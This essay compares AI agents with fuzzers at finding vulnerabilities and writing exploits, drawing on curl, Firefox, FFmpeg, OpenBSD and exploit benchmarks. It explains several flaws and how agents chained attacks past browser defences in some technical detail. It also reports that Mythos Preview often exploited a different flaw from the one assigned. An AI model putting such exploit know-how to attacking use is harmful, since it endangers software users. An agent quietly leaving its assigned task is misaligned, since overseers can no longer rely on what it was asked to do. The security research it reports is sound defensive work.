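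In a single Firefox release, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April, Mozilla shipped fixes for 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

A browser is far larger than curl, but the order in which the projects used their tools also matters. Before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers it natural that the first tools found more, since there were more bugs left and they were easier to find. Mozilla had also used language models on Firefox, but its agent pipeline was only a few months old.

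The two projects also grade flaws differently. Mozilla rates a bug high if normal browsing can trigger it and a sanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error. It generally doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit the bug, because it assumes that one could with enough effort. The curl team has been raising its requirements for even the lowest grade, so a memory error that Mozilla would rate high could count as "just a bug" in curl.

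The unit of counting also varies. Projects publish vulnerabilities under identifiers from CVE, a public numbering system, and Mozilla gives each group of bugs reported by its own staff a single identifier. Firefox 150 had three such groups, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs, which can be counted as three CVEs or 316 bugs.

Besides the 271 bugs, Mozilla's total for April included 41 from outside reporters and 111 from other internal work. Mozilla divides those 111 roughly into thirds: bugs that the agent pipeline found with Mythos Preview but Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs that the pipeline found with other models, and bugs from other techniques such as fuzzing. The older techniques therefore found about 37 bugs, or 9% of the total. That is more than Mozilla fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025, so fuzzing and manual inspection were still finding bugs, and the agents found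 others in addition.

Some of those bugs were in places where fuzzers do poorly. Firefox runs the code from a website in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage if an attacker takes it over. Mozilla let the model change the code inside the sandbox, as a successful attacker could, to look for escapes. Mozilla describes such bugs as notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing and says that AI analysis covers them much more comprehensively. The agents often tried a type of escape that outside researchers had used in earlier years, but these attempts failed because Mozilla had since changed Firefox's design to block it.

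### What later scans of curl found

By August, Stenberg reported that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own system on the code and sent 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) presents the result as a victory over the leading laboratories. AISLE sells this service, but curl's maintainers had published the empty results beforehand, and they decided which reports to accept.

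In October, curl released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities. One was a high-severity memory error in the code for uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic. Stenberg (2026) notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021. Anthropic found the error, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November 2026. The May scan covered HTTP/2 and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, according to its report, so either the scan missed this error or a programmer introduced it afterwards.

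Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service modelled on OSS-Fuzz, produced the next large batch in November.

| Scan of curl in 2026 | Claimed vulnerabilities | Accepted by curl |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| AISLE, August | 29 reports | 6 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

An empty list therefore shows that one system has stopped finding flaws, and says little about how many remain.

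AISLE's six flaws are the best evidence from curl of a difference in reach. Judging by their titles, one is a memory error and the other five break security rules. For instance, a tab character gets a cookie past a restriction on where curl may send it. A fuzzer can execute such code millions of times without a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these flaws logic bugs, meaning that the software violates the implicit rules for how it should work. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

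According to Stenberg, AI tools can do several things that older code analysers can't. They can detect code that doesn't do what a programmer's comment describes, or that contradicts a protocol's specification. They can also check code for computers on which curl's developers can't run their usual tools. But Stenberg had not seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability, only more instances of the usual mistakes.

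These observations are compatible, because a fuzzer can be unable to detect even a familiar mistake. It is less clear how much of the difference lies in the search. If a programmer wrote a check that flagged every time curl sent a cookie to the wrong place, a fuzzer might find some of the same flaws, and the agent's contribution would then be identifying what counts as a failure.

### How often the reports are right

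In 2025, curl received so many worthless AI-written reports that it ended its bug bounty payments on 1 February 2026. When the project returned to its old reporting platform in March, the reports had improved. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024, although almost every report now involved AI. Developers from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (Internet Security Research Group, 2026) finds that a report in 2026 probably points to a real bug but is often wrong about its severity or whether an attacker could exploit it.

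The OSS Scanner's reports on curl show the same pattern. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) classifies the 45 claimed vulnerabilities as 5 real ones, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 that were not bugs and 1 that was completely wrong. The last recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 5 (11%) identified a vulnerability. About 43% of ordinary reports to curl earlier in the year turned out to be bugs but not vulnerabilities.

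The radare2 project had a better experience with the same scanner. radare2 is a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, with more than a million lines of code and a single main maintainer, who writes under the name pancake. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 reports from the scanner, which pancake tested without noticing any false positives. Each came with a way to reproduce the problem and a crash log from a sanitizer. pancake had already fixed everything that an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year. A correct report does not necessarily describe a serious vulnerability, however, and the two projects may have different thresholds for what counts as one.

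A crash found by a fuzzer is real evidence of a fault, but according to Groß's figures, only 37 of Fuzzilli's 178 vulnerability reports led to a fix, largely because many crashes had the same cause. With an agent's reports, maintainers must more often decide whether a real fault matters. Stenberg writes that the bugs the scanner finds tend to be ones no user has ever run into.

### The PHP flaws and the rate of exploitation

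Researchers using AI have found some very serious flaws that attackers can exploit. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported them after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), reported no mass exploitation.

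The PHP case shows that models can help people find critical flaws in widely used software. It is weak evidence about how models compare with fuzzers, because researchers chose where to look and nobody reported giving a fuzzer the same code, time and definition of failure.

Google's analysis suggests that the flaws AI tools find tend to be more dangerous. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run instructions on someone else's computer. The tools may be better at finding such flaws, but people who pay for an AI audit also have reason to direct it at the code where a flaw would do the most harm.

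The security company VulnCheck found in July 2026 that attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. One would expect a low rate if defenders find most of the flaws and fix them before publishing the details. The rate also depends on how quickly users install updates and which products criminals prefer to attack. Comparing AI with fuzzing would require the exploitation rate for flaws of similar age and severity that fuzzers had found in the same software.

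### New tools and old code

The number of bugs found can surge even if a new tool is no better than the old one, but the totals have strongly impressed some experts. Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quotes a comment that people had found 3% of all critical software bugs in recorded history within the past month, and agrees that "It is a new world out there."

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each of two tools can find a random half of them. Developers run the first tool for years and fix all 500 flaws it finds. They then try the second tool, which finds about 250 flaws in its first month because the others it could have found are already fixed. The first tool finds nothing that month. The second tool leads by about 250 to 0 even though the two are equally good, and the result would be reversed if the developers had used them in the opposite order.

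V8 and Firefox fit this pattern. Agents and fuzzers roughly tied on V8, where both searched new code. On Firefox, where agents searched code that fuzzers had tested for years, the agent pipeline found about nine times as many bugs in April as all the older internal techniques. Differences between the two browsers, their fuzzers and the models could also explain some of the difference in results, so the comparison is only suggestive.

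The first-look effect weakens the claim that agents are better than fuzzers, but it does little to weaken the claim that they are different. In the example, the second tool finds 250 flaws that the first cannot. But two fuzzers that miss different flaws could produce the same result, and nobody would call that a difference in kind. A stronger test is whether the surge lasts after agents have also gone over the code several times.

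curl is the furthest along. Stenberg noted in April that someone expected a plateau within a few years, as happened with fuzzing. Instead, the flow of reports increased. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl received more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026 mentions about ten a day. This doesn't show that each search was still productive, because far more people were searching and the models kept improving. The severity of the finds has mostly stayed low, with October's memory error as the main exception.

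### Flaws per dollar

None of these records shows how much it costs to find a flaw. Groß says that engineers have done some work to make ClusterFuzz efficient but no similar work on BigSleep, and that nobody has tuned either system for cost per bug. Mozilla doesn't say how much it spent on computing to find its 271 bugs. Anthropic supplied curl's scans, so the project didn't pay for the tokens.

Without cost figures, nobody can estimate k, an agent's advantage per unit of compute, from the production record. BigSleep tied with Fuzzilli on V8, but it could have needed a tenth of Fuzzilli's budget or ten times as much. Gondar's costs per flaw come from a controlled experiment on known flaws, where the researchers could stop each run at a set time. In production, the cost per flaw would also have to include searches that found nothing.

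Human labour may be a larger expense than computing. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. At curl, the maintainers spent days assessing the scanner's 45 reports, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks after the reports arrived. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but most fixes needed further human work. The load became so heavy that curl made all low- and medium-severity reports public on 26 October, partly so that outsiders could help, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

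## Individual flaws that years of fuzzing had missed

The flaw people cite most often as evidence of a difference in kind is a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, the video-processing library. Claude Mythos Preview found it in the spring of 2026, and FFmpeg's developers have since patched it. Few programs have received as much fuzzing. The flaw was in the code throughout the two years of continuous fuzzing that Google (2014) reported, which ran on some 500 processor cores at first and later on 2,000.

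### A counter that runs into a marker

H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block, which it may use only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every block. Until FFmpeg assigns a block to a slice, the block's entry in the table holds a marker that means "no slice yet".

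The marker is 65,535, the largest number that fits in a 16-bit table entry. The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never gets near the marker. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, one is numbered 65,535. When FFmpeg decodes a block of that slice at the edge of the picture, it compares the slice's number with the marker in the neighbouring entry, finds them equal, and treats a nonexistent block as a real neighbour. It then writes outside the memory it has reserved.

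FFmpeg had used this marker since 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't rate it as critical. They think it would be hard to build a working exploit, because an attacker could write only a few bytes in the wrong place.

Fuzzers run this code constantly, because decoding H.264 video uses the table. But the last of 65,536 slices takes much the same path through the code as the second. AFL puts all edge counts of 128 or more in the same range, so it soon stops keeping files just because they have more slices. Even if a mutation could double the number of slices, going from 128 to 65,536 would take nine doublings, and AFL would have to make them all at once because it would keep none of the intermediate files.

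Besides favouring small files, AFL caps inputs at 1 MB, according to GitHub, which leaves 16 bytes for each of the 65,536 slices. *Detecting a 21-Year-Old FFmpeg Vulnerability Using LLM-Augmented Datalog Analysis* (tosanjay, 2026) points out that every slice header must also pass many validity checks. A random change usually breaks something, so random mutation is extremely unlikely to produce such a frame.

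A fuzzer written to generate valid H.264 video with extreme numbers of slices could probably find the flaw. But someone would first have to think of testing the number of slices, and that idea was a large part of what the model contributed.

People were finding flaws of this sort by reading code before language models could. GitHub describes one in Poppler, a PDF library, where an attacker could increase a 32-bit counter until it wrapped around to zero. The demonstration took 12 hours to run, whereas fuzzers typically allow each input a few milliseconds. GitHub recommends static analysis, symbolic execution or manual code review for such flaws. The FFmpeg case is good evidence that an agent can find flaws that ordinary coverage-guided fuzzing cannot practically reach, but a human reviewer can find them too.

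### Two harmless mistakes in OpenBSD

Carlini and colleagues also describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw combines two mistakes in the code that handles internet connections. When data goes missing on the way, the receiving computer can report which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but didn't check the start, a mistake that was harmless by itself.

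The other mistake was that OpenBSD would crash if a single report both removed the only gap on the list and added a new one. An attacker could trigger this remotely because OpenBSD did not check the start of the range. The start had to be lower than one number and higher than another, larger number, which would normally be impossible. But these are 32-bit numbers that wrap around, and OpenBSD's comparison gives wrong answers for numbers about two billion apart, so an attacker could choose a start that satisfied both conditions.

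A random number would rarely do this, and it would also have to arrive when the list held exactly one gap. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how much fuzzing this part of OpenBSD had received, so the case is weaker evidence of fuzzers' limits than the FFmpeg one, though it is impressive as reasoning about code.

### What the searches cost

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It produced several dozen findings besides the flaw just described. On FFmpeg, several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000 and found several more vulnerabilities.

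The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so finding the flaw meant paying for the failed runs too. Counting only the successful try would also make a fuzzer's discoveries cost almost nothing, because that try lasts a few milliseconds. If a run has one chance in a thousand of finding a particular flaw, the expected cost is that of a thousand runs, or nearly $20,000. Dividing the total by all the findings gives a much lower figure, perhaps $500 each if there were 40, but it counts a minor bug the same as one that lets a stranger crash the machine.

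The $10,000 FFmpeg budget is small for fuzzing. At the computing price in the Java experiment with Jazzer, it buys a little over 20 years of processor time, which Google's 2,000 cores used about every four days. If the agent had only been applying more compute to the same search, Google should have found the flaw many times over.

The price also seems to have fallen quickly. In June 2026, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000*, an agent from the security start-up depthfirst found 21 more flaws in the library, some over 20 years old. The search cost $1,000, or about $48 per flaw. The comparison with Anthropic's search is loose, because the two companies may count flaws and expenses differently.

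### Flaws that no harness led to

Fuzzers also missed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, for probably two decades. Google used a language model to write new harnesses for projects in OSS-Fuzz, and in 2024 a conventional fuzzer using one of them found the flaw. Google believes the existing harnesses, all written by people, could not have exposed it.

Fuzzing had missed the OpenSSL flaw because nobody had connected the fuzzer to the right code in the right way, not because the flaw was too subtle for the method. The same effort covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects and found 26 vulnerabilities, in projects that had already received hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing.

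OpenSSL has 139 fuzzers by GitHub's count, so it was not a neglected project. A harness can miss a flaw in a function it tests if it never uses the settings under which the function fails. In cJSON, a small data-format library, the model's harness exposed a vulnerability in a function that a human-written harness had already been testing. The video decoder dav1d, which is widely used in web browsers, had a flaw that occurs only when it decodes with several threads. Galloway (2024), who found it, had expected the decoder to have excellent fuzzing coverage.

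Some projects that are nominally under continuous fuzzing get very little of it. A GitHub researcher found 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework, after OSS-Fuzz had tested it for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code. A few projects in OSS-Fuzz fail to build, so the service doesn't fuzz them. Saying that a flaw "survived years of fuzzing" therefore means little until someone checks whether the fuzzers ran the code that contains it.

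A missing harness only partly explained why fuzzing had missed an earlier flaw in SQLite, a database engine. BigSleep found this memory error in 2024, and Google Project Zero (2024) believed it was the first previously unknown, exploitable one that an AI agent had found in widely used software. The researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems. One function was written for column numbers of zero or more and did not handle the value −1, which SQLite uses as a special marker, so it could write to memory just before the start of a block.

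A one-line database query was enough to trigger the flaw, so the researchers asked why fuzzers had missed it. The OSS-Fuzz harness left out the extension that contained the function, and another harness included an older version without the flaw. They then ran AFL on the same program they had given the agent, after checking that its sample files contained the necessary keywords. AFL found nothing in 150 processor-hours. They concluded that a fuzzer would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an input very close to the one that caused the crash.

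This experiment is more informative than the original miss, but 150 processor-hours is a short run, and AFL is poorly suited to database queries because most of its mutations produce invalid ones. The researchers thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. The flaw was also new, and SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release, so it had not survived years of testing.

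The agent found the flaw partly by trial and error. It started with a vague hypothesis about how SQLite plans certain queries, and the test it wrote crashed the program because of a slightly different mistake. It explained the cause clearly only after the crash.

Unlike the OpenSSL flaw, the FFmpeg flaw passes the test. An ordinary harness for H.264 video reaches the faulty comparison, and a new harness of the same type would be little more likely to produce a frame with 65,536 slices. To prove that fuzzing can't find the flaw, someone would still have to repeat the SQLite experiment on FFmpeg, with a large budget and a fuzzer designed for H.264.

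### How many of the findings hold up

Case reports describe selected successes. Carlini and colleagues describe a few flaws they considered particularly interesting, out of thousands of findings. Any new flaw in heavily fuzzed software is also bound to be one that fuzzers missed, so a list of such flaws can't show how often agents miss flaws that fuzzers find.

The costs for OpenBSD include the unsuccessful runs, which addresses part of this criticism. Carlini and colleagues also report running Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in software from OSS-Fuzz. Roughly 9% of the runs produced a crash, compared with about 4% for the two previous Claude models. A fair comparison with fuzzing would also require knowing how many new crashes another round of fuzzing would have found in the same places.

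Another objection concerned the number of vulnerabilities claimed. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had found thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but its contractors had manually reviewed only 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. The sample may not have been random, because Anthropic sent the findings it considered most severe for review first. A random sample of that size would estimate the rate of exact agreement to within about five percentage points. Developers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so outsiders could inspect very few of them.

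By May, according to Anthropic, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings, more than half of them without outside review, to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629 of the findings.

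The high confirmation rate indicates that most of the findings were real, but it is weaker evidence that they were important. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers won't fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the public record about five months after the project began, when it contained 202 fixed findings and 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Where both ratings were available, the model had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

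In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. But patches lag behind discoveries, and Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would also help attackers.

The types of flaw matter more than their number for the comparison with fuzzing. Many entries in Anthropic's published list are memory errors, which a fuzzer with a sanitizer could detect if it reached them. Others cause no crash for a fuzzer to detect, as with the logic bugs in curl. A flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, let an attacker forge certificates for any website. Another, in the messaging platform Rocket.Chat, let anyone bypass the login and become an administrator.

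### Recognising a flaw and finding it

AISLE, the company behind the August scan of curl, challenged the idea that these discoveries required Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller, cheaper models the code that contained two of the flaws, the OpenBSD one and a 17-year-old buffer overflow in FreeBSD, a related operating system. All eight recognised the overflow, including a model that costs $0.11 per million tokens, but only one worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw. Fort did not test the FFmpeg flaw.

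Each model received only the relevant function and some context, which removed most of the search. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files, so pointing to the right one provides about 15 bits of information. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) adds that AISLE's prompts came close to describing the flaws. The OpenBSD prompt included an instruction to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around.

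Anyone searching a whole project must also deal with false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and that a model correctly flags 90% of the flawed files but also flags 5% of the sound ones. About 1,760 files will be flagged, and only 9 of them will contain a serious flaw. The same model would score 90% on a test that used only flawed files, and a model that flagged everything would have passed the FreeBSD test.

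At a reader's suggestion, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. Fort takes this as a reason to put a good filtering system around the model.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much it helps a model to be told where a flaw is. It ran five publicly available models eight times each on the file that contained the OpenBSD flaw. A model named the right function as its main finding in only one of the 40 runs, and its explanation of the flaw was incomplete. When Semgrep supplied only that function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified at least part of the flaw in every run. Neither test required the models to choose the file.

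Whether a model finds a flaw in a whole file depends on how the tester organises the work. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, a model divided the file into pieces and separate agents examined each piece. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs with this setup, though it had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, and GPT-5.4 never found it. Vidoc spent up to $30 per file, so a thousand files could cost $30,000, somewhat more than Anthropic spent on OpenBSD.

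Neither model fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw. Both flagged the same general part of the decoder as suspicious but missed the collision between counter and marker. tosanjay's system, which combines a language model with formal rules, found the collision, but only after its operators had told it to look for mismatched number sizes and counters without limits. The rules flagged a different counter, and the language model then connected it to the slices. Because the answer was already public, this success is weak evidence that the system would have found the flaw unprompted.

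### AISLE's answer

AISLE responded to the objection about location by scanning entire projects. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that sends every file in a project to a cheap model, which writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. The program has no agent loop and never runs the code it scans. It covered the 7.5 million lines of the FreeBSD kernel in about ten hours. The model calls for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the related tests cost less than $100 in total.

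Hundreds of findings passed the program's own review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants. Several were real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old, though FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious that error was.

Fort tested the known FreeBSD overflow separately, on the one file that contained it. Six models detected it in 13 of 18 runs. In 18 runs on the repaired file, they wrongly reported it once. Fort argues that a full scan would give the same result because the program examines each file independently. This is reasonable for detection, but a reviewer would still have had to pick the flaw out of hundreds of candidates, and Fort doesn't say how highly it would have ranked. Fort also doesn't report rediscovering the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and expects such a simple scanner to miss many complex logic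 errors.

Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, relies on the public record of AISLE's full system. The system found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026. On FreeBSD, AISLE and Anthropic each had three published vulnerabilities. Fort limits the claim of matching Mythos Preview to finding flaws, not writing exploits, and describes finding them as "more like search than an IQ test". Someone who has lost their keys in a huge building can likewise hire a genius to guess the room or send a hundred competent people to check every room.

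AISLE's analogy supports the view that compute can replace some of a model's intelligence, but it compares a strong language model with many runs of weaker ones, all of which look for flaws by reading code. Fuzzers had been trying inputs on OpenSSL for years, and some of the flaws that AISLE found there were more than 25 years old. If cheap models can find such flaws too, Mythos Preview is less exceptional than Anthropic suggested, but reading code still differs from mutating inputs.

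## From a flaw to a working attack

A fuzzer's job is done once the program crashes. An attacker usually still has most of the work to do, because a crash on its own only stops the program. Exploit writing is therefore a good case for testing range of tasks, meaning whether agents do work that a fuzzer would not do however much compute it had.

To take control of the photo viewer, an attacker has to overwrite something important with a useful value and keep the viewer running long enough to act on it. Modern defences make this harder. Some rearrange a program's memory each time it starts, and others confine the program so that controlling it gives access to little else. An attacker may need a separate step to get past each defence, and later steps depend on what the earlier ones produced. The attacker therefore has to find a sequence of actions, whereas a fuzzer only has to find one input.

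The number of possible sequences multiplies with each step, as in the game-like search for flaws. An attacker who could confirm each step before starting the next would avoid most of that work, but the program gives little sign of whether a step has worked. A crash is a success in fuzzing, but in exploit writing it usually means that the attempt failed, and a nearly correct attempt may crash in the same way as a hopeless one. The sanitizer also stops the program at the first illegal memory access, before an attack can go any further. For this reason, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of exploit writing, had to use OSS-Fuzz programs rebuilt without their sanitizers. Exploit writers have to create their own feedback, for instance by inspecting memory in a debugger after each step.

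Wang and colleagues trace one such sequence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received a five-line JavaScript program, originally from Google's ClusterFuzz, that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error message in the ordinary version. The agent worked out how to make the same flaw corrupt the ordinary version, used that to read a little off-limits memory, and extended this access until it could run a forbidden command. When one shortcut failed, the agent changed its plan. The test ran with several of V8's usual defences switched off, and the agent failed when they were on.

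### Exploit writing before language models

Researchers had automated parts of this work long before language models could do it. Their approach, called automatic exploit generation, typically uses symbolic execution with the added condition that the attacker's data must determine what the program does next. According to Wang and colleagues, these methods often handled only certain classes of flaw (such as buffer overflows), followed a fixed plan of attack, or required that some defences be off or that memory be laid out in a known way. The researchers had in effect chosen many of the attack's steps beforehand and left the solver to fill in the values.

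DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 went further. The competing systems had to find flaws in compiled programs without the source code, prove them with working attacks and patch their own copies of the programs, with no human help. The winner was Mayhem, from ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon research. A machine had therefore gone from flaw to exploit on its own ten years before Claude Mythos Preview.

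But the setting was far simpler than a real computer. The programs were written for the contest and ran on a special operating system with only seven system calls, the requests a program can make to it. Linux has several hundred. Mayhem also entered the capture-the-flag competition at that year's DEF CON, a hackers' convention, and finished last against the human teams.

### An experiment limited by its budget

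In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* on a test of agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents had to exploit a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. An earlier agent of Heelan's had found the flaw, and it had no public exploit. Across six scenarios with different defences and goals, the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

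The agents needed less than an hour for most scenarios, and a full run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario combined several modern defences with a version of QuickJS that had all its functions for opening files removed. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150.

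Heelan gives two conditions under which the only limit on a task is how many tokens someone can use. The agent must be able to search the possible solutions without human help, which requires an environment to work in, suitable tools and enough competence to make sensible decisions. It must also be able to check its answer quickly and accurately without human help. Exploits are easy to check. For example, if a program that has no means of opening a network connection opens one after the attack, the exploit works.

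Fuzzing has met both conditions for decades when the goal is a crash, because the harness provides the place to work and the sanitizer provides the check. In Heelan's experiment, agents met them for exploits too, and harder scenarios took more tokens until the budget, not the model, was the limit. This supports the view that exploit writing is a search that more compute can solve. But much depends on the condition about competence, because a fuzzer with the same program, the same check and any number of processors would not have made sensible decisions about the next step.

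Heelan notes two limits to the result. QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The agents used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit writers normally do, and only the combinations were new.

Heelan expects the experiment's results to carry over less well to work inside someone else's network. An exploit writer can crash a private copy of the program as often as necessary, but an intruder who makes one mistake may alert the defenders and lose access for good. Using more tokens doesn't give the intruder more attempts. Most of the cyber ranges on which agents have done well lack active defenders.

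### Exploits for real browsers and operating systems

Tests published since April 2026 use harder targets. The table shows how many times two Claude models gained full control, meaning they could run any instructions they chose or determine what the program did next.

| Test | What the agent starts with | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Known crashes | 2 of several hundred attempts | 181 of 250 attempts |
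| OSS-Fuzz projects | Only the software | 0 of about 7,000 runs | 10 of about 7,000 runs |
| ExploitGym | A flaw and an input that triggers it | 15 of 898 flaws | 157 of 898 flaws |
| ExploitBench | A flaw and its patch | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 of 41 flaws |

In the Firefox test reported by Carlini and colleagues, the models attacked the browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview gained partial control in 29 further attempts.

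In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model must find a flaw itself before exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on five levels of severity, from a basic crash to complete control. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten fully patched targets.

Mythos Preview's higher crash rate gave it more chances to gain full control, but that explains only part of the difference. About one in 60 of its crashes led to full control. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would have gained full control four times on average from its roughly 265 crashes, with about a 1% chance of never doing so.

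ExploitGym covers 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent has two hours to retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. Mythos Preview's successful attempts averaged 55 minutes and about 225 calls to the model. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the 898 flaws can lead to such an attack. Counting only those flaws would raise Mythos Preview's score from 17% to about 27%.

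The agents didn't always attack the flaw they were given. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw, and Wang and colleagues did not count them. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. In rarer cases, agents decided that the supplied flaw was useless and looked for another, and a few ran a fuzzer to find one. In those runs, fuzzing was one of the tools the agent used, and only for part of the job.

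Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic describe the remaining test, ExploitBench, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, who had led the team behind Mayhem, created it. It divides an attack on V8 into 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one, so partial progress counts. All the models could trigger the flaws. Only those from Opus 4.6 onward made any progress inside V8's sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. One other model gained full control on two flaws, but it used its own proprietary system instead of the common test setup.

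### How much the Firefox result depends on two bugs

The Firefox figure of 181 exploits drew the sharpest criticism. Flyingpenguin's security blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that another model had found the flaws, that Mozilla had already patched them, that nearly every success used the same two flaws, and that the test left out the browser's main defences. The Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's own report on testing the model, confirms all four points.

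The first two matter least. The test was designed to measure exploit writing, so it is reasonable to supply the flaws, but the result then doesn't show whether the model can find them. On the OSS-Fuzz projects, the model did find the flaws itself, in current software. A patched flaw could make the test too easy if the model could learn from a published exploit, so ExploitGym rejects attempts that reproduce a known one.

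A stronger objection is that the exploits relied on few distinct flaws. Opus 4.6 had supplied crashes in 50 categories, and Mythos Preview had five attempts starting from each. It nearly always ended up using the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. When Anthropic removed them, the share of attempts that achieved full control fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The 181 exploits are therefore repeated solutions to a few problems. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

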